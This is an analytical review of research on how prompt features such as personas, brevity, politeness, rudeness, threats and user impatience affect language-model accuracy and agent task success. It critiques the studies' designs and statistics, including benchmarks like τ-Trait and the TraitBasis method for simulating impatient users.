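Two of their examples suggest why. Asked to draft an email requesting feedback on a financial report, a model with a writing persona added a subject line and specific points for the supervisor to comment on, and its score rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. Asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, a model correctly answered 35/36 without a persona but miscounted the outcomes with a maths persona. The persona seems to lead the model to write like an expert, which helps with emails but not with counting. Some of the gain may also come from how LLM judges score answers, since Hu and colleagues think the science persona helped mainly by producing the structured format that these judges rate highly.

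Other recent results are mostly close to zero. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), detailed profiles of scientific professions changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points over nine benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to +0.2. The matching profession did no better than an unrelated one. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) measures the quality of answers instead of accuracy. A general expert role raised the average score only slightly on questions asking for advice, from 4.376 to 4.387, and lowered it on conceptual questions from 4.435 to 4.330. The score probably dropped because experts' terminology and caveats make a simple explanation harder to read.

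The most favourable evidence for personas comes from *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the type of expert, personas helped or made no significant difference on 78–100% of the tasks. However, giving the model an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered performance by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure overstates the usual effect because it uses the worst result among several names and colours for each task. Even so, a tester who writes "You are Gustavo, an expert in algebra" should also try other names before drawing conclusions about the effect of the expertise.

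These experiments test only part of DINGO's role-play style. They assign a role and measure how well the model answers, whereas in the project manager conversation the user continues the role-play over several messages. A model could score well on MMLU when assigned the role of project manager and still fail to stay in that role over several messages.

### Short requests and missing information

A request can be short because the user leaves out small talk or because the user leaves out something the model needs. "Prove Pythagoras' theorem for right triangles" is complete in six words, but nobody could answer the nine-word question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" without more information. DINGO's definition requires a concise question to be clear as well as direct, which seems to exclude the snowball question, but an annotator who judged only by length would label both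 concise.

Gu and colleagues also blur the distinction between a short question and a short answer. They call the lamp question that forbids an explanation "more concise". It asks for a shorter answer, but the question itself has 23 words, only one fewer than the plain version.

*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) compares complete prompts with prompts that lack necessary information, using mathematics, medical questions and coding. The complete prompts scored between 10.9 and 95.3 points higher. Automatic methods for improving prompts did not close the gap, since rephrasing cannot restore a number that the user never gave. Because the incomplete prompts ask for something the model cannot fully know, these figures are not evidence against concise wording.

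Models often fill such gaps without comment. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed details from programming tasks and had models attempt each one repeatedly. The resulting programs disagreed 2.79 times as often as those for the original tasks. Yet on 50.3–73.0% of the incomplete tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all ten programs behaved the same way. Consistent answers are therefore a poor sign that a short request was clear, because the model may have made the same guess every time.

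*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports an experiment with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, though not reliably. But putting all the requirements into one prompt made performance worse, because the models struggled with long, complicated instructions. Either a short or a long prompt can therefore perform better, depending on which requirements the long one adds.

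Measuring the effect of brevity alone requires a short and a long prompt with the same information. The bulleted lists that Laban and Hayashi used as a control come close, since they present each instruction as a series of short statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did as well with the lists as with the original instructions, while three of the weaker models lost between 8% and 14% of their performance. The lists also changed the layout and may have lost a few details, so those losses cannot be attributed to shorter wording alone.

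## Polite and command: the tone of a request and its measured effects

DINGO gives each labelled example exactly one of three attitudes, which describe the user's tone towards the model. Gu and colleagues define polite as asking with "gentle words", for example "Could you answer the question...", and command as asking in "a strong and imperative tone", such as "Summarize this passage: ...". The third attitude, impatient, is for users who urge the model on.

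The first two definitions can apply to the same sentence, because one depends on word choice and the other largely on grammar. "Please summarise this passage" contains a gentle word and an imperative verb. Gu and colleagues labelled a similar request, "please explain this question step by step", as polite in one of the examples they showed GPT-4. They apparently let "please" outweigh the imperative, but they don't state a rule, so another annotator could reasonably choose command.

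Other requests fit neither definition. "What is the capital of Peru?" is neither especially gentle nor imperative, and the scheme has no neutral value for it. The scheme also has no value for rudeness, so an annotator would probably put "Summarise this passage, you idiot" under command, together with the civil "Summarise this passage".

### Politeness and directness

Politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in 1978, is based on face, the self-image that people want others to respect. A request slightly threatens the listener's face because it limits their freedom to act. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) describes the theory's two main ways of softening this threat. Speakers can use positive politeness, which affirms the listener, for instance with a compliment, or negative politeness, which reduces the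 imposition through hedging or indirectness, as in "Sorry to bother you, but could you explain this?"

A speaker can also make the request without softening it. This isn't necessarily rude. For example, "Hold the ladder!" wouldn't cause offence coming from someone who is about to fall. The linguist Jonathan Culpeper treats impoliteness as a separate strategy, which may involve insults or condescension.

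Directness is a separate matter. In the 1980s, Shoshana Blum-Kulka and others ran a project comparing requests across languages, and ranked them by how openly the speaker states what they want. Direct requests include bare imperatives and statements such as "I want a summary". Next come conventionally indirect requests such as "Could you...?", and last come hints. Users can be polite, plain or rude at any of these levels:

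| Form | Plain | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | "Summarise this passage." | "Please summarise this passage." | "Summarise this passage, you idiot." |
| Statement of a want | "I want a summary of this passage." | "I'd be grateful for a summary of this passage." | "I want a summary, not more of your rubbish." |
| Conventional question | "Can you summarise this passage?" | "Could you please summarise this passage?" | "Can you summarise this without messing it up?" |
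| Hint | "This passage is very long." | "Sorry, this passage is very long." | "Even you could shorten this passage." |

DINGO's polite label roughly matches the polite column and its command label the top row, so the two labels overlap in one cell and leave several others empty.

Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, recorded politeness and command separately. They studied 30 conversations in which people followed a recipe with help from a chat assistant that a person secretly operated. Two linguists agreed perfectly about where users wrote "please", but their agreement on direct requests was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Direct requests were rare, and the linguists differed over whether "start" on its own was a command or a sentence fragment.

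The most polite participant in that study never wrote "please". This person thanked and praised the assistant, apologised to it once, and moved through the recipe using hints such as "I'm ready for the next step". An annotator who looked only for "please" and "could you" would miss these signs of politeness.

In prompts to a language model, the bare imperative is usually the neutral form. The neutral prompt in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) begins "Provide the single letter corresponding to the correct option", which has the same grammar as DINGO's example of a command. A program that rates the emotional content of words scored this prompt at exactly zero. DINGO's command label therefore probably covers many users who have no particular attitude, and a score for it would be weak evidence of how models respond to brusqueness.

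### Early results from 2023 models

Most experiments on tone compare polite prompts with rude ones, so they test a wider contrast than DINGO's. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and asked native speakers to rank them. They then gave the models multiple-choice exams, including 5,700 MMLU questions in English. These are the English scores:

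| Politeness level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (most polite) | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 |
| 7 | 58.3 | 78.7 | 55.3 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 78.6 | 52.2 |
| 5 | 58.1 | 78.2 | 50.8 |
| 4 | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 1 (rudest) | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 |

The rudest prompt, which called the model a "scumbag", clearly lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Llama 2 fell almost to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Part of the drop may come from refusals rather than worse reasoning. Yin and colleagues note that models may refuse to answer very disrespectful prompts, and a refusal would normally count as a wrong answer.

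GPT-4 shows no such pattern. Its best score came at level 4 and its worst at level 3, five points lower, and it did slightly better with the rudest prompt than with the most polite one. If politeness were the cause, neighbouring levels should give similar scores. The gap more likely comes from some other difference between the two prompts, but one prompt per level is too few to tell.

Yin and colleagues also had the models summarise news articles. Tone hardly affected how closely the English summaries matched the reference summaries, but the summaries became shorter as the prompts became less polite. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, they became longer again when the prompts were extremely rude.

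### Fifty questions about GPT-4o

The best-known result in favour of rudeness comes from *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). They used ChatGPT to write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, and created five tones by adding phrases before the questions. A very polite prompt might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one might begin "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Over ten runs with GPT-4o, average accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

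On a 50-question test, that gap is two questions. At its simplest, it could come from two answers changing from wrong to right. If tone had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so two changes would go in the same direction half the time.

Dobariya and Kumar nevertheless found statistically significant differences between eight of the ten pairs of tones. Their tests compared the ten runs with each other, and every run used the same 50 questions. Repeated runs show how much GPT-4o's answers to those questions vary, but they can't show whether the result would hold for other questions.

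A rerun shows how little the significance tests meant. In a follow-up also called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put the same 50 questions to GPT-4o again in February 2026:

| Tone | 2025 experiment | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The steady rise did not appear in the rerun. In 2025, very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones (p = 0.0024, meaning that random variation between runs alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap this large), but in the rerun they did significantly better (p = 0.023). Each gap was less than one question.

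The tones were also less distinct than their names suggest. Every prompt in the 2025 experiment, even the insulting ones, contained "Please answer this multiple-choice question." Some of the rude prompts also told the model to "try to focus", which is both advice and an insult.

### Counting questions instead of runs

A better test treats each question as one observation. For question *i*, let *dᵢ* be the model's accuracy in one tone minus its accuracy in the other, averaged over all runs. With *N* questions, the estimated effect of tone is the mean of these differences, Δ, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

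Δ ± 1.96 *s*/√*N*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. Extra runs make each *dᵢ* more precise but don't increase *N*.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used this method with 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout with very polite, neutral and very rude prompts, borrowing their phrases from the 50-question experiment. This gave 54 comparisons, one for each pair of tones, model and subject. Only four were significant:

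| Model and subject | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, philosophy | Neutral minus very rude | +3.11 | 0.81 to 5.41 |
| GPT-4o mini, philosophy | Very polite minus neutral | −2.14 | −3.77 to −0.51 |
| Llama 4 Scout, philosophy | Neutral minus very rude | +3.22 | 0.87 to 5.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout, professional law | Neutral minus very rude | +1.93 | 0.06 to 3.80 |

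With 54 comparisons at the 5% level, chance would produce about three significant results. Cai and colleagues did not adjust for this, so each of the four significant results is weak evidence. But all four favour the neutral prompt, and very rude prompts did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons that included them and better in five. Each very rude score appears in two of those comparisons, so the count overstates the evidence. Still, it suggests that insults slightly reduce performance and certainly don't improve it.

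The effect on Llama 4 Scout is clearer when the subjects are combined. On 1,015 humanities questions, it scored 1.94 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones (interval 0.74 to 3.14). In the combined science results, GPT-4o mini scored significantly higher with very polite prompts than with very rude ones, by 1.39 points, although Cai and colleagues say that significant effects appear only in the humanities. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect anywhere.

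These intervals also show that a test of tone with only 50 questions is too small to detect effects of this size. With about 1,000 humanities questions, the interval for GPT-4o mini extends roughly 1.2 points either side of the estimate. Halving that width would take about 4,000 questions, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

### Seven tones, tested twice

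The 2026 follow-up by Dobariya and Kumar also includes a larger test of ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They added two extreme tones, telling the model that it is "never wrong" in the sycophantic prompts and threatening to destroy it if it fails in the others. The models had to answer with a single letter.

Scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied by about two points or less across the seven tones. Scores for the two smaller models varied much more. GPT-5 nano's score fell from 82.4% with neutral prompts to 71.2% with threats. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 70.9% with neutral prompts, 64.2% with threats and 60.5% with flattery.

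The results for Flash Lite are the most reliable. The model gave practically identical answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar compared the answers question by question instead of testing variation between runs. Flattery, threats and severe rudeness significantly reduced accuracy. Ordinary politeness and mild rudeness made no significant difference.

Even here, the prompts differed in more than tone. A neutral prompt had no introductory phrase, whereas one of the flattering versions put 31 words of praise before the question. Some of the damage could come from having any irrelevant text there. A control prompt with 31 words about the weather would help separate the effect of flattery from the effect of irrelevant text.

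Kumar and Dobariya dealt with the length problem in their July 2026 study of inference cost, meaning the cost of running a model to produce its answers. They used 570 questions from the same exam and the same four models, but wrote new introductory phrases of 18 to 25 words for every tone, including neutral. They also told the models to reason step by step. The table shows which tones gave the highest and lowest accuracy in each experiment:

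| Model | May: highest | May: lowest | July: highest | July: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral, 81.33% | Threatening, 79.28% | Rude, 89.04% | Neutral, 87.84% |
| GPT-5 nano | Neutral, 82.37% | Threatening, 71.25% | Very rude, 86.98% | Polite, 86.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening, 90.74% | Neutral, 89.42% | Neutral, 90.12% | Rude, 87.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite, 72.98% | Sycophantic, 60.53% | Neutral, 88.25% | Rude, 85.26% |

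Between the May and July experiments, the neutral tone went from best to worst for GPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stable preference for one tone would not reverse like this. The wording of each tone also changed between the experiments, and "neutral" meant no introduction in May and a 20-word instruction in July.

The gaps for the small models also shrank, from 11.1 to 0.8 points for GPT-5 nano and from 12.5 to 3.0 for Flash Lite. Giving a model room to reason may make it less sensitive to tone, much as it helped Lee's models respond to doubt. The new wording could also explain the change, because the July threats and flattery were shorter and milder.

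Tone had a much larger effect on the length of the answers. Flash Lite used an average of 1,222 tokens with the neutral prompt and 2,195 with the polite one, 80% more. (Kumar and Dobariya report this as 44.3% because they divide by the larger number.) Companies charge for each token a model produces, so the polite version would cost considerably more to answer.

However, the July prompts also differed in their constraints. The rude one tells the model not to "give any extra text", and the very rude one forbids "useless commentary". GPT-4o gave its shortest answers to the rude prompt, but it may simply have been following that prompt's instruction. Flash Lite gave its shortest answers to the neutral prompt, which asks for a single letter. The polite prompt asks the model to read the question "carefully". These are different requests by the test of equivalent wording described earlier.

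Some of the individual answers suggest how such an instruction can reduce accuracy. One physics question concerns an object launched from a moving truck. With the rude prompt, Flash Lite applied the standard rule that a 45-degree launch travels farthest, ignored the truck's motion and got the answer wrong. With the neutral prompt, it worked through the full calculation in 10,358 tokens and got the answer right. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that the model got wrong with the rude prompt but right with the neutral one. Since the overall gap is 17 questions, about eight must have gone the other way. A split of 25 to eight is unlikely to be chance, although Kumar and Dobariya chose the pair of tones with the widest gap from 21 possible pairs. The split is stronger evidence of harm from telling a model to hurry past its reasoning than of harm from rudeness.

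### Tone in longer answers

Multiple-choice scores could miss effects of tone on explanations, advice and other writing. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested for these effects with PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. They gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored the 22,500 replies from 0 to 1.

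PLUM's categories follow Brown and Levinson and Culpeper, and they treat the bald command as separate from rudeness. This makes it the closest match to DINGO's distinction. The table gives the average score over the five models for each category, calculated from the published results:

| Category | English example | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive politeness | "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
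| Negative politeness | "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain..." | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Bald command | "Explain quantum entanglement." | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |
| Positive impoliteness | "Seriously? You don't already know..." | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Negative impoliteness | "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |

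The category made a significant difference only in Spanish, where both kinds of rudeness scored higher than positive politeness. Mehta and colleagues recommend polite or direct prompts in English and deferential ones in Hindi, but the differences in those languages could easily be due to chance. To explain the Spanish result, they suggest that Spanish speakers are more comfortable with assertive language. This may be right, but they didn't test it against other explanations, such as differences in how the scoring programs handle Spanish.

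Their headline improvement of up to 11% is for conversations that began politely rather than rudely, whatever the tone of the final request. In English, Llama 3 scored 0.639 after polite messages and 0.578 after rude ones. The average effect for English was smaller, at 0.030 points, but significant. Part of the score measures how similar the reply is to the user's earlier messages, so a calm reply may score lower after a string of insults even if it is just as good.

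A more basic problem is that the score doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. It averages eight qualities, such as readability, grammar and how smoothly one sentence leads to the next. A reply could score well even if it falsely claimed that entanglement sends messages faster than light.

The examples also show that the categories are hard to keep apart. Mehta and colleagues' example of positive politeness begins "Could you please", but Brown and Levinson's theory treats that kind of indirectness as negative politeness. Mehta and colleagues still report strong agreement between annotators, at 0.83 after correcting for chance.

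Elsweiler and colleagues studied whole conversations instead of single replies. After analysing the 30 cooking conversations, they had language models play users with different manners, and simulated 18,000 more. Three small open models played the assistant. A program then counted the useful pieces of information in the replies for each step of the recipe. These are three of the five user profiles:

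| Assistant | Profile | Words per step | Pieces of information per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | Polite and engaged | 50.2 | 1.87 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Impolite | 66.2 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Hyper-efficient | 42.6 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Polite and engaged | 53.2 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Impolite | 63.2 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hyper-efficient | 42.8 | 1.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Polite and engaged | 38.3 | 1.68 |
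| Qwen 2.5 7B | Impolite | 44.4 | 1.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Hyper-efficient | 30.3 | 1.46 |

All three assistants wrote more for impolite users than for polite ones but gave them about the same amount of information, so the impolite conversations were less efficient. In the abstract, the reported drop in pieces of information per unit of energy is up to 48%, but in the detailed results it is about 33%. DeepSeek produced 1.979 pieces per watt-hour for polite users and 1.331 for impolite ones, which is 33% lower. The difference is 49% only if it is calculated as a percentage of the impolite figure.

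The profiles differ in what users ask for as well as in tone. Hyper-efficient users often just say "next", which needs only a short reply. Impolite users criticise answers with remarks such as "This is irrelevant!", and an assistant might reasonably reply with a longer explanation. The experiment is good evidence that different kinds of user get different conversations, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from politeness.

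### What the experiments support

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from their design. With 50 questions, a change in one or two answers can reverse the order of the tones, and tests based on repeated runs can make either order look significant. When the phrases for each tone also differ in length or add instructions, those differences cause part of the effect. But some of the disagreement is probably real. In May 2026 tests using the same 570 questions and the same phrases, flattery cut Flash Lite's accuracy by ten points but barely affected the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

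The evidence against a general benefit from rudeness is fairly strong, since the result that made the idea popular disappeared when the same researchers repeated the experiment. There is also reasonable evidence that extreme insults, threats or flattery can worsen the performance of some models, mostly older or smaller ones. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of any effect on current systems is unknown. Tone affects the length of replies more strongly and more consistently, although whether they get longer or shorter depends on the model and the exact words.

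DINGO's distinction between polite and command is narrower than the contrasts above, and the measured effects of such differences on accuracy are close to zero. Cai and colleagues made 18 comparisons between very polite and neutral prompts and found one significant difference, in favour of neutral. In a May 2026 study, ordinary politeness raised accuracy by half a point for Gemini 2.5 Flash and made no significant difference for the other three models. In PLUM, bald commands scored slightly higher than positive politeness in all three languages, but the differences were not significant.

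None of these experiments separates the effect of "please" from the effect of the request's form. Dobariya and Kumar's polite prompts include both "Please answer the following question" and "Could you please solve this problem", which DINGO's definitions distinguish by grammar. A tester could measure each effect by writing four versions of every request: "Summarise this passage", "Please summarise this passage", "Can you summarise this passage?" and "Can you please summarise this passage?" Comparing the versions with and without "please" would show the effect of that word, and comparing the imperatives with the questions would show the effect of directness.

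## Impatient: urgency and pressure from the user

Gu and colleagues define DINGO's remaining attitude label, impatient, as urging the model "to respond to a certain aspect during the questioning process". Their example is "Answer this question directly: ..., hurry up!"

The example also fits their definition of command, because it opens with an imperative. But an instruction can be impatient whether it is polite or a command. "Summarise this passage" is a command with no urgency, while "Could you please answer quickly?" is both polite and impatient. An annotator who can choose only one attitude for that question has to ignore either the politeness or the impatience. Labelling time pressure separately from politeness would let the annotator record both.

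The best answer depends on why the user is impatient, as with the ambiguous "hurry up!". The best answer to "My train leaves in five minutes, which platform is it?" gives the platform number first. If a user writes "I've asked you this three times" and the previous answers were unclear, the best answer may be longer than they were.

### A phrase, a mood or a trait

Impatience can appear as a phrase in one message, a mood that grows over a conversation, or a lasting trait of the user. A phrase such as "hurry up!" is the easiest to test, because a tester can add or remove it without changing the rest of the prompt. A user with the trait is curt from the first message, with any assistant.

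A mood like impatience is hard to study because it depends on what the model has done. A customer may begin with "Could you please book me a table?" and end with "Stop wasting my time," so no single attitude label describes the whole conversation. A poor model also makes more of its users impatient, so low scores in impatient conversations don't show that impatience caused them.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates customers whose mood worsens as they deal with an agent, here a language model that can use software tools to do things such as book a train. A customer becomes more likely to have an outburst each time the agent reports a failure, or when the task is still unfinished after the customer has supplied every detail. The program randomly chooses whether the outburst is abuse, a threat (such as legal action or a public complaint)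 or a demand to hurry. After the outburst, the customer stays cynical. Only the demand to hurry clearly matches DINGO's definition of impatient. The abuse and threats are closer to the rude prompts in the politeness experiments.

### How TraitBasis makes a simulated user impatient

The usual way to give a simulated user a trait is to describe it in the prompt. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes TraitBasis, a method that instead changes the activations of the model playing the user. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each of its layers. The paper applies the method to impatience, confusion, scepticism and incoherence.

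1. The researchers take four pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair respond to the same message, but only one shows the trait. In one pair, a support agent tells the customer to deactivate an old device. The ordinary customer agrees, while the sceptical one doubts that it will help.
2. They run each reply through the model and average its activations over all the tokens, which gives one vector (a list of numbers) per reply at each layer.
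3. They subtract the ordinary reply's vector from the other one and average the four differences. Unrelated differences between the replies should largely cancel out.
4. While the model plays the user, they add the resulting vector to its activations, multiplied by a number that sets the strength of the trait.

If *pᵢ*⁺ and *pᵢ*⁻ are the vectors for the two replies in pair *i*, the trait vector is

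*v* = ¼ Σ (*pᵢ*⁺ − *pᵢ*⁻)

and each activation *h* at the chosen layer becomes *h* + *αv*, where *α* is the strength. To choose the layer, He and colleagues generated conversations with each one and asked five annotators which showed the trait most clearly. One pair of replies was too few, and using more than four brought no further improvement. To create a user with two traits, they add both vectors.

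They compared TraitBasis with prompting, with fine-tuning (further training) on about 13,000 examples, and with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on for each trait. These are the human annotators' judgements:

| Method | Realism (Elo rating) | Stronger version of the trait correctly identified | Trait faded during the conversation | Both traits identified in a mixed user |
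|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraitBasis | 1,624 | 97.5% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,561 | 95.0% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Prompting | 1,530 | 75.0% | 94.3% | 37.9% |
| LoRA | 1,285 | 68.8% | 86.0% | Not compared |

Elo ratings are based on pairwise choices, and a 63-point lead means annotators would prefer TraitBasis to full fine-tuning about 59% of the time. TraitBasis's bigger advantage is that the trait lasts longer. If a prompted user's impatience fades in 94.3% of conversations, much of a long test has a fairly patient user. The comparison with prompting isn't entirely fair, however, because GPT-4.1 played the prompted users and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B played the others.

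The trait grew stronger in 52.4% of TraitBasis conversations. He et al. count this as realistic, and their instructions to annotators describe impatience as including "noticeable escalation". Their impatient user therefore combines a lasting trait with a mood that intensifies. One of their sample lines for a highly impatient user, which asks why the agent is "giving me the runaround", is also more a complaint than a demand for speed.

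### Results on τ-Trait

He and colleagues used TraitBasis to extend τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. A program grades the agent by comparing the final state of the company's database with the correct one, so an agent that books the wrong flight fails even if the conversation was pleasant. The extended version, τ-Trait, keeps the airline and retail tasks and adds 35 tasks in telecoms and telehealth.

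The table shows how much each agent's success rate changed with impatient users. The last column is the average for all four traits, calculated from the published results with the three task groups weighted equally.

| Agent | Airline, impatient | Retail, impatient | Telecoms and telehealth, impatient | All traits and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −12.8% | −2.6% | −3.9% | −6.9% |
| GPT-4o | −4.4% | −25.9% | −16.9% | −15.5% |
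| Kimi K2 | −6.2% | −31.2% | −14.7% | −17.0% |
| GPT-5 | −22.5% | −62.6% | −11.5% | −26.6% |

These are relative changes, so a drop of 62.6% would take a success rate of 60% down to about 22%.

The abstract gives average drops of 4–20%, and the introduction mentions drops of up to 46% for single models, but some of the full results exceed both figures. The 46% drop is for Kimi K2 with confused users in retail. GPT-5 lost considerably more with impatient users on the same tasks, and its average drop is also above 20%. The introduction's examples don't include GPT-5, so He and colleagues may have added it later without updating the summary figures.

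Despite the paper's title, confused users caused a larger average drop than impatient ones (21.6% against 17.9%). But the two traits overlap. In one of the pairs that define confusion, the supposedly confused customer asks, "Why for the sake of god is it taking so long?" This clearly expresses impatience, so some of the drop attributed to confusion may come from impatience.

The researchers' contact address is at Collinear AI, which sells this kind of testing and benefits if agents appear fragile. They have published the benchmark, so others can check the results.

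### Tone or missing information

He and colleagues attribute the drops to changes in the user's style of interaction, but the steered users may also have given the agents less information. In one example, a customer wants to move several flights from business class to economy. The ordinary simulated user cooperates, and the agent succeeds. The steered user asks "Why should I even bother giving you all these details?" and gives a user ID but resists giving the booking numbers. He and colleagues describe this user as withholding information.

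The agent in that conversation also submitted a booking change with the cabin still set to business, then told the customer that the change to economy was done. Missing information doesn't explain that error, so the example fits both explanations.

The method may even make withholding information part of a trait. In another of the sceptical pairs, a support agent asks the customer to redeem a code and share it. The ordinary customer sends the code, and the sceptical one refuses to go on without confirmation. The replies differ both in doubt and in whether the customer provides the code, and averaging across pairs won't remove the withholding if several pairs share it.

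He and colleagues also had a steered model reword 200 fixed tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of whether a model calls the right software functions. Impatient wording cut GPT-4o's score by 40.7% and Kimi K2's by 48.3%. The rewording was meant to preserve what the user wanted, but losing a file name or number would make the correct call impossible. Someone would need to check the rewritten tasks before attributing such large drops to tone.

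A proper control would use four simulated users: calm and forthcoming, impatient and forthcoming, calm and withholding, and impatient and withholding. Both forthcoming users would give the same details at the same points in the conversation. If the agent did worse with the impatient one, tone would be the cause. If it did about equally well with both forthcoming users but badly with both withholding ones, the cause would be missing information.

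The experiment by Shim and colleagues comes close to the forthcoming half of this design. Their program tracks which details the customer has given, adds any that are missing before the conversation ends, and repeats any run in which the customer still leaves something out. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings:

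| Agent | MultiWOZ, cooperative | MultiWOZ, impatient | τ-bench, cooperative | τ-bench, impatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.7% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23.6% | 26.7% | 12.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.8% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.3% | 41.0% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 47.5% | 21.8% | 17.8% |

On average, impatience lowered scores by about six points on MultiWOZ and three on τ-bench. GPT-4.1 mini's scores hardly changed, while Llama 3.1 70B lost 15 points on MultiWOZ. This is fairly good evidence that a user's impatience can worsen some agents' performance even when they eventually receive all the information. When they receive it could still differ, because an angry customer may supply a detail later than a calm one.

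Shim and colleagues suggest that apologies explain the harm. All five agents apologised much more to impatient customers, which used up some of the 30 steps they had to finish each task and could also provoke the customer further. But running out of steps can't be the whole explanation, because when the limit was raised to 50 steps on MultiWOZ, Qwen3 30B still completed only 41.0% of tasks with impatient customers, against 47.8% with cooperative ones.

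Training can help models complete more tasks for impatient users. A small Qwen model trained only on conversations with cooperative customers completed 91.6% of tasks for such customers and 85.1% for impatient ones. Adding difficult customers to the training data raised the completion rate for impatient customers to 89.6%.

*ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) varied whether the customer was angry, impatient or vague, testing all eight combinations with GPT-4o as a shop's customer-service agent. GPT-4o completed 58.3% of tasks when the customer was calm, patient and clear. Changing only one trait lowered this to 55.0% for an angry customer, 48.1% for an impatient one and 45.0% for a vague one. Averaged over all the combinations, anger lowered the completion rate by 2.5 percentage points, impatience by 5.9 and vagueness by 8.3.

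Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of impatience to customers not staying long enough to give the agent what it needs. The results support this, since impatience made no difference when the customer was calm and already vague, perhaps because there was little useful information left to lose. The evidence is thin, though. The experiment used only 20 tasks, chosen because the customer's character mattered to them, so a gap of ten points amounts to two tasks.

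*CRAB-Bench* (2026) offers some further support. Replacing ordinary simulated users with more human-like ones cut agents' pass rates by 19–57%. The change mainly affected whether agents reached the right solution, while measures of their conversation, such as factuality, barely changed. The paper attributes this to human-like users sharing information differently.

Missing information therefore probably explains a good part of the larger drops on τ-Trait. None of these more controlled experiments used GPT-5, so it is unknown how much of its 62.6% drop is due to missing information.

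### Simulated personalities and real people

Some testers treat impatience as one part of a broader personality. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system from Agarwal, Das and colleagues at PayPal, gives each simulated user a score from 0 to 1 on each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Patience isn't one of these, so a tester adds it as an extra score. A program turns the scores into written instructions for the model that plays the user. For example, agreeableness below 0.2 becomes "competitive, skeptical, challenging".

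Agarwal and colleagues report that one customer-service task had a pass rate of 100% with some personalities and 50% with others. That experiment had only 19 conversations across five tasks and four personalities, so a single conversation could produce the gap. The system also sets personality by prompt, and traits set that way usually faded in the TraitBasis comparison.

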